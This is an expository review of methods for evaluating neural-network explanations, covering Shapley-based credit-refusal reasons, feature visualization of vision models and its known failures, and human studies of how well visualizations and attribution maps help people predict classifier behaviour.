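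Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation must describe the model's behaviour accurately, but a list of scores or inputs doesn't specify a claim about that behaviour. They reject the idea that the criteria are imperfect measurements of one quantity, and the example of $\min(1, a+b)$ supports them. Both scores for "$a$ alone" are exact, so more data or better sampling would not reduce the difference between them.

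### Reasons for refusing credit

Their case study concerns the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. The law requires a notice to give the principal reasons for the decision, and the official interpretation requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender scored. In 2022, Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing these reasons. It groups related inputs into factors, compares the applicant's score with that of an approved reference profile, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference among the factors. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

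Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing the notice that is most faithful by a particular criterion. To apply this criterion, one replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values and measures how closely the improvement in the applicant's score follows the fraction of the named factors replaced. They then examine two of the choices within this criterion.

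The first is the reference profile. Suppose each missing year of credit history adds 0.2 to the log-odds of default and each missed payment adds 0.5, and the applicant has two years of history and three missed payments. Against a reference with 20 years of history and no missed payments, history contributes 3.6 and missed payments 1.5. Against a reference with five years and no missed payments, history contributes only 0.6, and missed payments, still at 1.5, become the main reason. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice explains why the lender refused rather than approved and should help the applicant qualify. One of the methods in the official interpretation likewise compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their example uses a profile at the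 favourable 75th percentile on every input.

The other choice is how to treat factors that interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither raises them alone. Past delinquency adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each interacting factor, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's use of credit wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check that record.

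Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also give different results for this notice. Removing delinquency and inquiries lowers the log-odds by 5.5, while removing delinquency and one of the interacting factors lowers them by 7, so the second pair is more comprehensive. Keeping only delinquency and inquiries adds 5.5, more than keeping any other pair, so the bank's choice is the most sufficient.

Ranking factors by their individual effects would not solve the problem. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, as in $\min(1, a+b)$ with $a = b = 1$, removing one alone does not change the score, so neither gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat interactions. They say only that anyone who relies on Shapley values must explain why the factors with the largest shares of the score are the reasons an applicant most needs to know.

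### How far the intended use settles the choice

The view that the use must justify the criterion is convincing for conflicts like the one over "$a$ alone", where each criterion tests a different claim, but it is less convincing for baselines. A reference applicant near the threshold defines a comparison that people care about, but no use justifies a grey patch as a baseline when the network classifies the patch as an object. The test then measures the wrong thing, and a researcher should correct it whatever the explanation is for. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of reference can be a matter of purpose in some settings and of measurement in others.

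A purpose can also be too vague to settle the choice, as it is for the credit notices even with a statute and an official interpretation to consult. A developer could also search the eight criteria and 11 baselines for a combination that favours a preferred method, then describe a purpose that fits it. Shanklin and colleagues ask evaluators to publish their choices with reasons, which would make this easier to notice, but fixing the criterion and the baseline before computing any scores would do more to prevent it.

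For a display that ranks the channels behind "Labrador retriever", the right measure depends largely on how the display will be used. An engineer who plans to suppress the top ten channels needs their comprehensiveness, measured by removing all ten together. A viewer who treats those ten icons as the whole explanation is relying on their sufficiency. If the display also prints a score beside each icon, infidelity is the relevant check on those scores, computed with removals like those the user has in mind.

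## Do synthetic visualizations activate a network as natural images do?

Deletion tests can mislead because they show the network images unlike any in its training data, and synthesized icons are also unlike those data. A designer who puts an icon beside a channel assumes that the pattern in the icon is what activates the channel in photographs too. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet) in *Don't trust your eyes*.

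### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues visualized units in the last layer, where each unit is known to represent one category. A good visualization of the "cat" unit should activate the paw and whisker detectors in earlier layers, as photographs of cats do. The researchers estimated that comparing photographs from all 1,000 categories would take about 1,800 years, so they drew ten categories at random. They made ten visualizations for each, using the method from *Feature Visualization*, and ran these and ImageNet photographs through the network, excluding photographs it misclassified. For each layer, they computed Spearman's rank correlation between the activations that two images produced.

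Three averages matter in each layer. Write $s_{\text{same}}$ for the similarity between photographs of the same category, $s_{\text{diff}}$ for photographs of different categories, and $s_{\text{vis}}$ for a category's photographs and its visualizations. The score is

$$\frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

The score is 1 if a cat visualization resembles a cat photograph as much as another cat photograph does, and 0 if the visualization resembles it no more than an aeroplane photograph does. With made-up similarities of 0.30 between two cat photographs, 0.20 between a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph, and 0.22 between a cat photograph and a cat visualization, the score is (0.22 − 0.20) / (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.2.

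The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, then rose towards the output. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation gave the same pattern. The late rise is unsurprising, since the optimization targets a unit in the last layer. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in its edges and colours, so they are less troubled by the low scores in the earliest layers than by those in the middle of the network, where units respond to parts of objects. They conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how the network processes natural images.

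A reviewer asked whether the visualizations scored badly only because they were unfamiliar to the network. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recomputed the two reference values with photographs from two other datasets. ImageNet-V2 has the same categories as ImageNet, but standard classifiers lose 10 to 15 per cent of their accuracy on it. NINCO contains only objects outside ImageNet's categories. In both sets, photographs of the same category still resembled one another far more than visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Moderate unfamiliarity therefore doesn't prevent two images of one category from producing similar activations. But this control compares unfamiliar photographs with each other, while the visualization score compares a synthetic image with a familiar photograph. Geirhos and colleagues also concede that visualizations may be further from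 the training data than NINCO is.

### Similar channels in different places

The correlation covers every channel at every position in a layer, which comes to 802,816 activations in the largest layer. A visualization can therefore score badly if it activates the right channels at the wrong positions.

Suppose a layer has an ear channel and a snout channel, each with a left and a right position. A photograph gives activations of 4 and 1 for the ear and 3 and 0 for the snout. Its mirror image gives 1 and 4 for the ear and 0 and 3 for the snout. Each channel has the same total in both images, but the rank correlation between the two lists of activations is −0.6. Photographs of one category also differ in layout, which lowers $s_{\text{same}}$ too, but most ImageNet photographs have one object near the centre, while visualizations often repeat a pattern across the whole picture. Some of the low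 similarity may come from this difference. Averaging each channel over its positions before computing the correlation would show how much. It would also suit the semantic dictionary better, since its icons stand for whole channels.

The scaling also makes scores noisy in layers where the two reference values are close. If they are 0.02 apart, a change of 0.01 in the raw similarity moves the score by half of its range. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where the gap was less than 0.01 and smoothed the curve over seven layers at a time.

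A visualization could pass the check and still suggest the wrong feature. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, but it would suggest that the unit responds to cows. Dataset examples have the same ambiguity, and they pass almost by definition because they are photographs.

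The result is good evidence that this method's pictures of categories produce unusual activation patterns in the middle layers. It is weaker evidence that the icons for hidden channels do the same, because Geirhos and colleagues didn't test those icons, since nobody knows for certain what the channels respond to. They recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always alongside other evidence such as dataset examples. They also showed that whoever controls a model can make its visualizations misleading.

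### Two units with the same extremes

Even a perfect visualization shows only an extreme of the unit's behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues asked how well someone could predict a unit's activation on a new image from the inputs that activate it most and least, together with the activations at those two points. Take two units that each receive a single input between 0 and 1:

$$f_1(x) = \max(0,\, 2x - 1), \qquad f_2(x) = \min(1,\, 2x)$$

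Both have a minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and a maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, so a visualization can show the same extremes for both. At $x = 0.5$, however, the first unit is at 0 and the second is at 1. Someone who has seen only the extremes can predict 0.5 and be wrong by 0.5 in either case. Any other prediction has a larger error for one of the two units. (Each function also reaches one of its extremes along a flat stretch. A slight slope there would make the extremes unique and barely change the other values.)

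The theorem extends this to any rule that makes predictions from the extremes. For every unit in several broad classes, another unit in the same class has the same extremes, and the rule's worst error on it is at least half the distance between the minimum and the maximum. Always guessing the midpoint keeps the error within half that distance, so the visualization doesn't improve this worst-case guarantee, although it may help with particular units.

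| What the user knows about the unit | What its extremes guarantee |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is part of a neural network | Nothing better than guessing the midpoint |
| It consists of straight pieces, or it only rises or only falls | Nothing better than guessing the midpoint |
| It is convex (it curves only upwards) | The worst error can still be a quarter of the range |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | Useful predictions only if the limit is low enough |
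| It is a weighted sum of two or more inputs plus a constant | No general guarantee, though some cases allow exact prediction |
| It is a straight line in one input, or constant | Exact prediction everywhere |

The slope limit restricts how the function can behave between its extremes. If the slope can be as high as 2, both $f_1$ and $f_2$ are possible. If it can't exceed 1, the only function that rises from 0 to 1 over this interval is $f(x) = x$, so the extremes determine the whole function.

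The guarantee can fail for a weighted sum of only two inputs. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the functions $x_1$ and $1 - x_2$ both reach their minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) they equal 1 and 0, respectively.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is a worst-case result about predictions for every possible input, including images that no camera would produce. Users of an interface mostly care about photographs, and the units were trained on photographs. Training might rarely produce pairs of units that share their extremes but differ badly in between. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they leave open how often networks learn them.

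People can also do better than chance with visualizations on some prediction tasks. This doesn't contradict the theorem. Under the theorem, a viewer's guesses may fit a particular unit, but the viewer can't be sure that they do from the extremes alone.

The argument also applies to dataset examples, since a handful of strongly activating photographs leaves a unit's other responses undetermined. It is therefore a reason to show more than the extremes, but not to prefer photographs to synthesized images. An input at $x = 0.5$ with its activation would distinguish $f_1$ from $f_2$, and Olah and colleagues looked at images from the whole range of activations before they trusted their icons. No finite number of examples determines an arbitrary function, but each one rules out some possibilities.

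If simpler units are more predictable, people should find their visualizations more helpful. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units for which earlier research had measured how well people could interpret them. They started from strongly activating photographs and ran the usual optimization, recording how sharply the gradient's direction turned from step to step. Units whose gradients turned less at the start tended to be easier to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36. They also measured simplicity by how far the whole optimization path strayed from a straight line, but this had a correlation of only 0.02 with interpretability. Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and the disagreement between the two measures supports that caution.

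### Keeping the optimization close to natural images

Researchers have tried to improve visualizations mainly by restricting which images the optimization can reach. The method that Geirhos and colleagues tested represents the image as a sum of waves. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* sets this out as an algorithm. It starts from random wave coefficients $z$. At each step it converts them into an image with the inverse Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$, applies a random shift, rotation or rescaling $\tau$, and adjusts the coefficients to raise the activation $a$:

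$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \eta\, \nabla_{z}\, a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(z_t))\big)$$

The constant $\eta$ is the step size. The paper used 1,000 steps for each picture and tested three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. It described the results based on visual inspection. MobileNet, the smallest network, tended to produce many copies of a ladybird or butterfly, while the transformer's pictures were diffuse and lacked clear boundaries.

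This formula lets the optimization make fine-grained waves much stronger than they are in photographs. MACO, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2023, prevents this by fixing the magnitudes of the waves and adjusting only their phases, as Picard and colleagues do for their baseline image. MACO adjusts the phases to maximize the unit's activation, whereas Picard and colleagues minimize the activations of a whole layer. Fixing the magnitudes keeps the overall balance of coarse and fine detail natural, but the picture can still contain thirty dogs instead of one.

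Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, found highly repetitive patterns in the images that the Fourier method and MACO made for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Their own method, VITAL, searches for an image that produces a distribution of activations in several layers similar to that of a set of reference images, instead of maximizing a unit's activation. The references for a category unit are random photographs of that category, and those for a hidden unit are the image patches that activate it most.

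To compare two distributions, VITAL sorts the activations of a channel over all positions and compares them rank by rank:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{k=1}^{P}\big(z_{(k)} - z'_{(k)}\big)^2$$

Here $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest activation for the synthetic image, $z'_{(k)}$ is the corresponding value for the references, and $P$ is the number of positions. Suppose an ear channel has three positions, with sorted reference activations of 0, 2 and 4. A synthetic image with activations of 0, 1 and 5 has a loss of (0 + 1 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.67. An image with an ear everywhere, giving 5, 5 and 5, has a loss of (25 + 9 + 1) / 3 ≈ 11.7. VITAL therefore penalizes repetition unless the references also contain it. Because sorting discards the positions, the loss doesn't measure whether the ears are on the head, which may be one reason VITAL still has trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

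Using references brings back a weakness of dataset examples. If a unit detects beaks and most of its reference patches contain grass, matching their activations will add grass to the picture. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by its relevance to the target unit before matching, mainly for hidden units. They compute relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation and write that any attribution method could replace it. The picture then depends on the attribution method, so visualization and attribution, which the 2018 article treats as separate parts, are no longer independent. A designer who replaces relevance propagation with guided backpropagation, which Görgün and colleagues also tried, may change the icons as well as the ranking.

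Görgün and colleagues evaluated VITAL on five networks, using both a study with human participants and automatic measures. The automatic measures include classification accuracy and the Fréchet inception distance, which compares synthetic and real images by the activations they produce in a separate network. They report that VITAL improves on earlier methods. However, VITAL copies statistics from real images, so measures of resemblance to real images favour it, and the human results matter more. VITAL takes about 40 seconds to produce a picture for a category and two to three minutes to produce one for a hidden unit. MACO takes 23 to 28 seconds for a category.

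### Drawing images from a generator

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that one extreme image is the wrong kind of explanation. They want a set of images that activate the feature strongly on average but otherwise differ as little as possible from natural images. If $p(x)$ is the probability of a natural image and $s(x)$ is the feature's activation, the distribution that meets this requirement is

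$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where a larger $\beta$ demands stronger activation. Imagine that 90 per cent of photographs give an activation of 0, 9 per cent give 1 and 1 per cent give 2. With $\beta = 1$, the shares become about 74, 20 and 6 per cent. Activation maximization would show only the last group, or something beyond it.

Zhou and colleagues sample images from $q$ with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn random noise into a realistic image by removing the noise in many small steps. Their method, EnergyDPS, estimates the finished image at every step and steers the process to raise the feature's activation. It needs no new training, but it is slower and uses more memory than methods that optimize a single image.

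Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 100 features from a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, trained on a layer of the vision model DINOv3. They compared it with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model produce activating images. They tuned each method to reach a similar activation, so that none could look better merely by activating the feature less. They measured image quality with two automatic scores, QualiCLIP and NRQM. Four people and two language models also rated sets of four images, without being told which method had produced them, for how clearly they showed a shared concept.

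| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Human rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 1.92 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.95 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.92 |

The two language models also preferred EnergyDPS, with average ratings of 2.90 and 3.09. A full-point difference on a four-point scale is large, even with only four human raters. But the raters judged whether the images had a clear common theme, so a clear but wrong theme would also get a high rating. Nobody checked whether the raters' descriptions predicted the feature's response to other photographs. The automatic scores have a similar limitation, because a generator trained on natural images has an advantage in image quality.

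Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's concern about using a second network to generate images applies here too. If every picture of a wing includes a bird, the feature may respond to birds, or the diffusion model may rarely draw wings without them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their reliance on natural images may hide unnatural patterns used by the network being studied. Those patterns may be the important ones for an engineer who wants to know why a classifier fails on strange inputs.

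Geirhos and colleagues recommend their check to anyone who proposes a new visualization method. They ran it only on the Fourier method, and the main experiments by Zhou and colleagues don't apply it to EnergyDPS or MACO. A good score would also be weaker evidence for some methods than for others. VITAL's objective already brings the activations of several layers closer to those of photographs, although unlike the check, it ignores their positions. EnergyDPS produces realistic images, which should raise its score in the early layers whether or not the images show the right feature. A more demanding test for these methods would compare the picture with photographs that contain the same objects but don't activate the unit.

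### Different pictures from the same method

Most of these methods start from random noise, so two runs on the same unit give different pictures. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) show how much the pictures can differ. TRIBE v2 is a model that uses a video network's activations to predict the brain activity a scanner would measure in people watching videos. Bladon and Bent synthesized still images to raise the predicted activity in each of seven brain regions, with five restarts per region. Neuroscientists already know roughly what these regions respond to, so the pictures can be checked against that knowledge.

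The researchers judged that each region's theme stayed the same across restarts and only the details varied. Images for the early visual areas showed small edges and swirls, and those for later areas showed larger patterns. Images for the motion area showed streaks, although every image was still. All five images for the fusiform face area (FFA) had eyes, noses or jaws, in different arrangements. But the researchers knew which region each image was for and what it ought to show. For a region that responds to scenes, they found only parallel lines and declined to interpret them further.

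The image with the highest predicted activity in the face area was not clearly the most face-like. Bladon and Bent recommend choosing representative images by inspection instead, and they replaced one of the five face images in their main figure with the clearest face their method had produced. They disclose the replacement, but the column no longer shows the ordinary variation between restarts. Choosing by inspection also favours images that match what the viewer expected to see, a particular risk for units whose function is unknown. An interface could avoid both problems by showing all the restarts.

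Activation is also a poor guide because optimization can push it far beyond the range of ordinary images. The main optimized face image had a predicted FFA activation of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face, 0.039 for a drawing and −0.020 for random noise. A colour version reached 0.343, but optimizing the colour added pink and teal texture that looks nothing like a face. The comparison used only one photograph, so the fourfold difference is a rough indication, but it fits what Geirhos and colleagues found in a classifier.

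A high activation doesn't make an image specific to its target either. The image for the region V3 activated V4 more strongly (0.251) than V3 itself (0.179), which a viewer couldn't tell from the image alone. Bladon and Bent describe this as the only exception, but in their figures the image for V2 also activated V1 slightly more (0.158) than V2 (0.138). Both cases occurred even though their objective subtracts the average activity of the rest of the brain's surface.

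### One feature seen in three ways

In a diffusion model, the starting image can determine whether feature visualization produces anything but noise. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) visualized features from one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model. They compared features from a sparse autoencoder with the layer's raw channels. Every run that began from random noise collapsed into noise, so they began from images made by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the layer's activations while the model generates an image.

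This starting image leaves traces in the visualization. While trying out settings, Szokalski and Modrzejewski saw a house-like shape in the steered image for one channel, then found the same shape for unrelated channels that had used the same random seed, so the shape came from the seed. Another feature produced human figures at two of the three stages of image generation they examined, but at the third the result was a plain image much like the steered starting image. Comparing different features under the same seed, and one feature under different seeds, helps to separate these effects from those of the feature.

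The study compares three kinds of evidence for feature 9984. The visualizations showed coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, at every stage and with all five seeds. The dataset examples contained many different objects, and their shared diagonal layout was easy to overlook. Steering produced uniform grey and beige images with no consistent diagonal. Szokalski and Modrzejewski conclude that the feature responds to diagonal composition, and that the examples alone would not have made this clear.

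The three views need not match. Dataset examples show when the feature is active in real images, a synthesized picture shows what could activate it, and steering shows how strengthening the feature changes the output. A feature might detect a diagonal without being able to create one, so the failure of steering here is weak evidence against the diagonal interpretation, particularly since the steering results depended heavily on the strength the researchers chose.

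The agreement between the pictures and the examples is more persuasive, but the strongest visualization had an activation of 10.6, whereas the feature reached only 3 to 4 in normal operation. The strokes therefore show what the feature responds to far outside its usual range. Szokalski and Modrzejewski also judged all the images by eye and selected the ones they present. Mirroring the dataset examples would be a simple test. It keeps the objects, colours and textures but reverses the diagonal, so the feature's activation should fall if the diagonal's direction matters.

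## What people can predict from visualizations and attribution maps

In most of the visualization studies described so far, researchers interpreted the pictures themselves. A stricter test is to ask people to use the pictures to predict something about the network that the experimenter can check. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) did this for channels in the middle layers of GoogLeNet, comparing dataset examples with synthetic images made by the method from *Feature Visualization*.

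### Choosing between two photographs

In a typical trial, one side of the screen shows nine images that strongly activate a channel, and the other shows nine that activate it as little as possible. These reference images are either all synthetic or all natural. Two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, appear in the centre, and the participant picks the one that activates the channel strongly. There is no time limit, and the right answer appears after each choice. For participants who knew nothing about neural networks, the researchers described the strongly activating images as the "favorite images" of a computer program.

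Ten people familiar with this kind of network took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. They chose correctly in 82 per cent of trials with synthetic references and 92 per cent with natural ones. Without references, their accuracy was close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They were also more confident with natural images and gave correct answers almost four seconds faster. Borowski and colleagues had included the natural images only as a baseline and were surprised that participants did better with them.

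A second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 other channels, varied how many reference images people saw. With nine images from each end of the range, accuracy was 91 per cent for natural images and 72 per cent for synthetic ones. With a single strongly activating image, it fell to 73 and 64 per cent. The single synthetic image is the closest condition to a semantic dictionary, which shows one synthesized icon per channel. Its 64 per cent is not much better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, even though the researchers had made the questions as easy as they could, with all the strongly activating photographs taken from the top 110 of 50,000.

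Borowski and colleagues defend using natural photographs in the question, though this might seem to favour natural references, because people mostly want to know how units respond to natural images. That is true of most interfaces. But the task also lets people succeed for the wrong reason. If a channel detects branches and its dataset examples all show birds on branches, the correct photograph probably shows a bird too, so a participant who thinks the channel detects birds will still choose it. Synthetic images are supposed to prevent this mistake, but the task doesn't penalise it.

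### Covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can predict how covering part of an image affects a channel's activation. They took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a square patch covering about a sixth of the picture. The patch was placed where it lowers the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to say which copy still activates the channel more. If the channel detects branches and the photograph shows a bird on a branch, a participant who thinks the channel detects birds would tend to choose the copy with the bird visible and the branch covered, and would be wrong.

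The main experiment had five groups of 50 online workers. Four groups each saw a different kind of reference image, and the fifth saw none. Accuracy was 60 per cent without references, 67 per cent with synthetic images, and 66 to 67 per cent with dataset examples, a mixture of the two, or dataset examples blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Only the group without references differed significantly from the others. The two lead researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the workers, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the low scores.

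Some rules that ignore the channel do nearly as well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object stays visible is 63 per cent accurate, and so is choosing the copy whose patch covers the more uniform area. The visualizations therefore improved accuracy by only about four points over guessing that networks respond to objects. The task may understate what people understood, because a large square can cover both the bird and the branch. Accuracy tended to rise when the two copies differed more in activation.

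In this task, natural images lost their advantage over synthetic images, and people did about equally well with both. Olah and colleagues had chosen synthesized icons to avoid spurious correlations. If the icons helped people isolate the cause of an activation, people should have done better with them in this task. Each score is uncertain by about four points, so a small benefit remains possible.

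### Larger networks and harder questions

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether networks newer than GoogLeNet have units that are easier to understand. It repeated the task with two photographs for 767 units from nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights and were trained on between about one million and 400 million images. More than 1,900 online workers gave over 130,000 answers, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

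With dataset examples, people scored around 80 per cent for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the two most recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were harder. Synthetic images were less helpful than dataset examples for every network tested with both. They helped more for a network trained to resist adversarial images (images with small alterations designed to cause errors), but still much less than dataset examples did.

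The 80 per cent accuracy depends on using extreme photographs in the questions. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the most strongly activating photographs with ones at the 99th percentile, which still activate the unit more than 99 in 100 others do, and made the weakly activating ones less extreme to match. Accuracy fell sharply with dataset examples and almost to chance with synthetic images. The activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top, so the harder photographs probably don't involve a different kind of response.

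This fits the theorem by Geirhos and colleagues that a unit's most extreme responses needn't show how it responds in between. It also supports the objection that people can solve the original task using easy cues. They can match a photograph to the most extreme examples without knowing enough about the unit to rank two ordinary photographs, which are mostly what users of an interface look at.

### An automated judge

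Running experiments like these on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about 25,000 dollars, according to a 2023 estimate. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the human participants with a program that compares images using DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity already trained to match human judgments.

For a question photograph $q$ and a set of reference images $E$, let $s(q, E)$ be their average similarity. The program first computes how much more each photograph resembles the strongly activating references $E^+$ than the weakly activating ones $E^-$:

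$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

If $q^+$ is the photograph that activates the unit strongly and $q^-$ the other one, the estimated chance of choosing correctly is

$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)}{\alpha}\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of $p$ over 20 such questions. Suppose $q^+$ has a similarity of 0.50 to the strongly activating references and 0.20 to the others, while $q^-$ has 0.25 and 0.30. The differences are 0.30 and −0.05, which are 0.35 apart. With $\alpha = 0.16$, $p$ is about 0.90. (The paper multiplies by $\alpha$ instead of dividing. Similarities between −1 and 1 would then never give a score above 0.65, but the paper reports scores of 0.99, so it presumably meant division.)

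Averaged by network, the program's scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the human results from the 2023 study. For single units the correlation was 0.80, and noise in the human data limits even a perfect measure to about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues then used the program to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks and tested 236 new participants on them. The correlation was 0.85, although choosing units from the two extremes makes a high correlation easier to reach. The team also scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that more accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units.

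The program measures only which photograph looks more like the references, without determining what the unit computes, yet this reproduces most of the variation in human scores. People may well be doing the same thing. If so, the task measures how much the images that most activate a unit resemble one another. That resemblance is necessary for a clear icon but not sufficient for understanding the unit.

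A designer should also be careful about using the score to choose between visualization methods, because its main validation used dataset examples, and Zimmermann and colleagues note that other kinds of explanation may need different settings. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes other automated scores for how clear a unit's examples are and how many concepts they contain, and reports that the scores often outperformed the human participants in its user studies.

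### Checking a classifier's answer with a heatmap

An attribution map explains a single decision, so experiments on these maps test how well people judge individual decisions. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed participants a photograph, the label a ResNet-34 had given it, and the network's confidence. Most participants also saw an explanation. They had to say whether the label was correct. The study used 320 lay participants, about half on ImageNet and half on Stanford Dogs, which has 120 breeds. No participant saw more than one kind of explanation.

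Two groups saw attribution maps, made either by Grad-CAM or by extremal perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the classifier's confidence in its label. Another group saw a heatmap from a separate program that marks the most prominent object without any information from the classifier. Another saw the three training images of the predicted category that were closest to the photograph in the classifier's last convolutional layer. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

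| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Prominent-object heatmap | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with the nearest images than with Grad-CAM or the prominent-object heatmap, and their results with the three kinds of heatmap didn't differ significantly. On the dog images, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbation or the nearest images than with no explanation. They may have accepted wrong labels because the nearest images showed similar-looking dogs of the predicted breed.

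These averages come from an unusual mixture of images, with one third correctly classified, one third ordinary mistakes and one third adversarial images that the network got wrong. If participants saw the three groups equally often, someone who rejected every label would have scored 67 per cent, higher than any of the results for dogs. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also calculated results without the adversarial images, weighting the rest by how often each kind occurs in the original datasets. On ImageNet, accepting only labels above a confidence threshold then scored 80.8 per cent, and people who saw only the network's confidence scored 84.8 per cent. People who saw any of the three heatmaps did about 6 to 8 points better than the threshold method.

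Heatmaps helped with ordinary photographs, but so did the prominent-object heatmap, which contains no information about the classifier. An edge detector's outline can similarly look like an explanation without containing any such information. Part of the benefit must therefore come from drawing attention to the object. The nearest images also help mainly with recognising what is in the photograph. For example, someone who has never seen a lorikeet can compare the photograph with three pictures of lorikeets. This is useful for checking labels, but it doesn't require understanding how the network reached its answer.

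Nguyen and colleagues tried the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP in a pilot but dropped them because the maps were too noisy to help. The experiment therefore compares methods already screened by how their maps looked.

### Learning to predict the classifier

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) came closer to measuring understanding by testing whether people could predict a classifier's answers. Participants first studied photographs along with the classifier's predictions and an explanation of each. They then predicted its answers for new photographs without explanations, because a map can reveal the answer. They never saw the true labels, so they had to learn what the classifier would say, including when it was wrong.

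The measure of usefulness is a ratio of accuracies:

$$\text{Utility} = \frac{P(\text{correct prediction after training with explanations})}{P(\text{correct prediction after training without them})}$$

The experiment had 1,150 online participants and three tasks. In the first, a classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background instead of the animal. In the second, a classifier sorted leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier had misclassified. The experiment ran in three sessions, with more training examples each time, and the final score combines all three. As a control, some participants saw maps of what stands out to the eye, computed without the classifier.

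| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

On the husky task, Grad-CAM raised average accuracy from about 62 to 82 per cent. The control map didn't help, so the gain depended on information about the classifier. On the ImageNet errors, no method helped, and Grad-CAM scored lowest. Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method tested, but Grad-CAM has a slightly higher average over the three tasks in the table (1.11 against 1.09).

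A plausible reason for the difference between tasks is that a heatmap shows which parts of the image influenced the classifier but not what it detected there. For the biased classifier, location is enough to reveal the bias, because the map highlights the snow instead of the dog. But when a classifier confuses two similar objects, a correct map may highlight the object whether the answer is right or wrong. Colin and colleagues conclude that better attribution methods won't be enough and that people also need other kinds of information. This could include an icon of the feature detected at the highlighted spot, as in the 2018 interface, but they tested only heatmaps.

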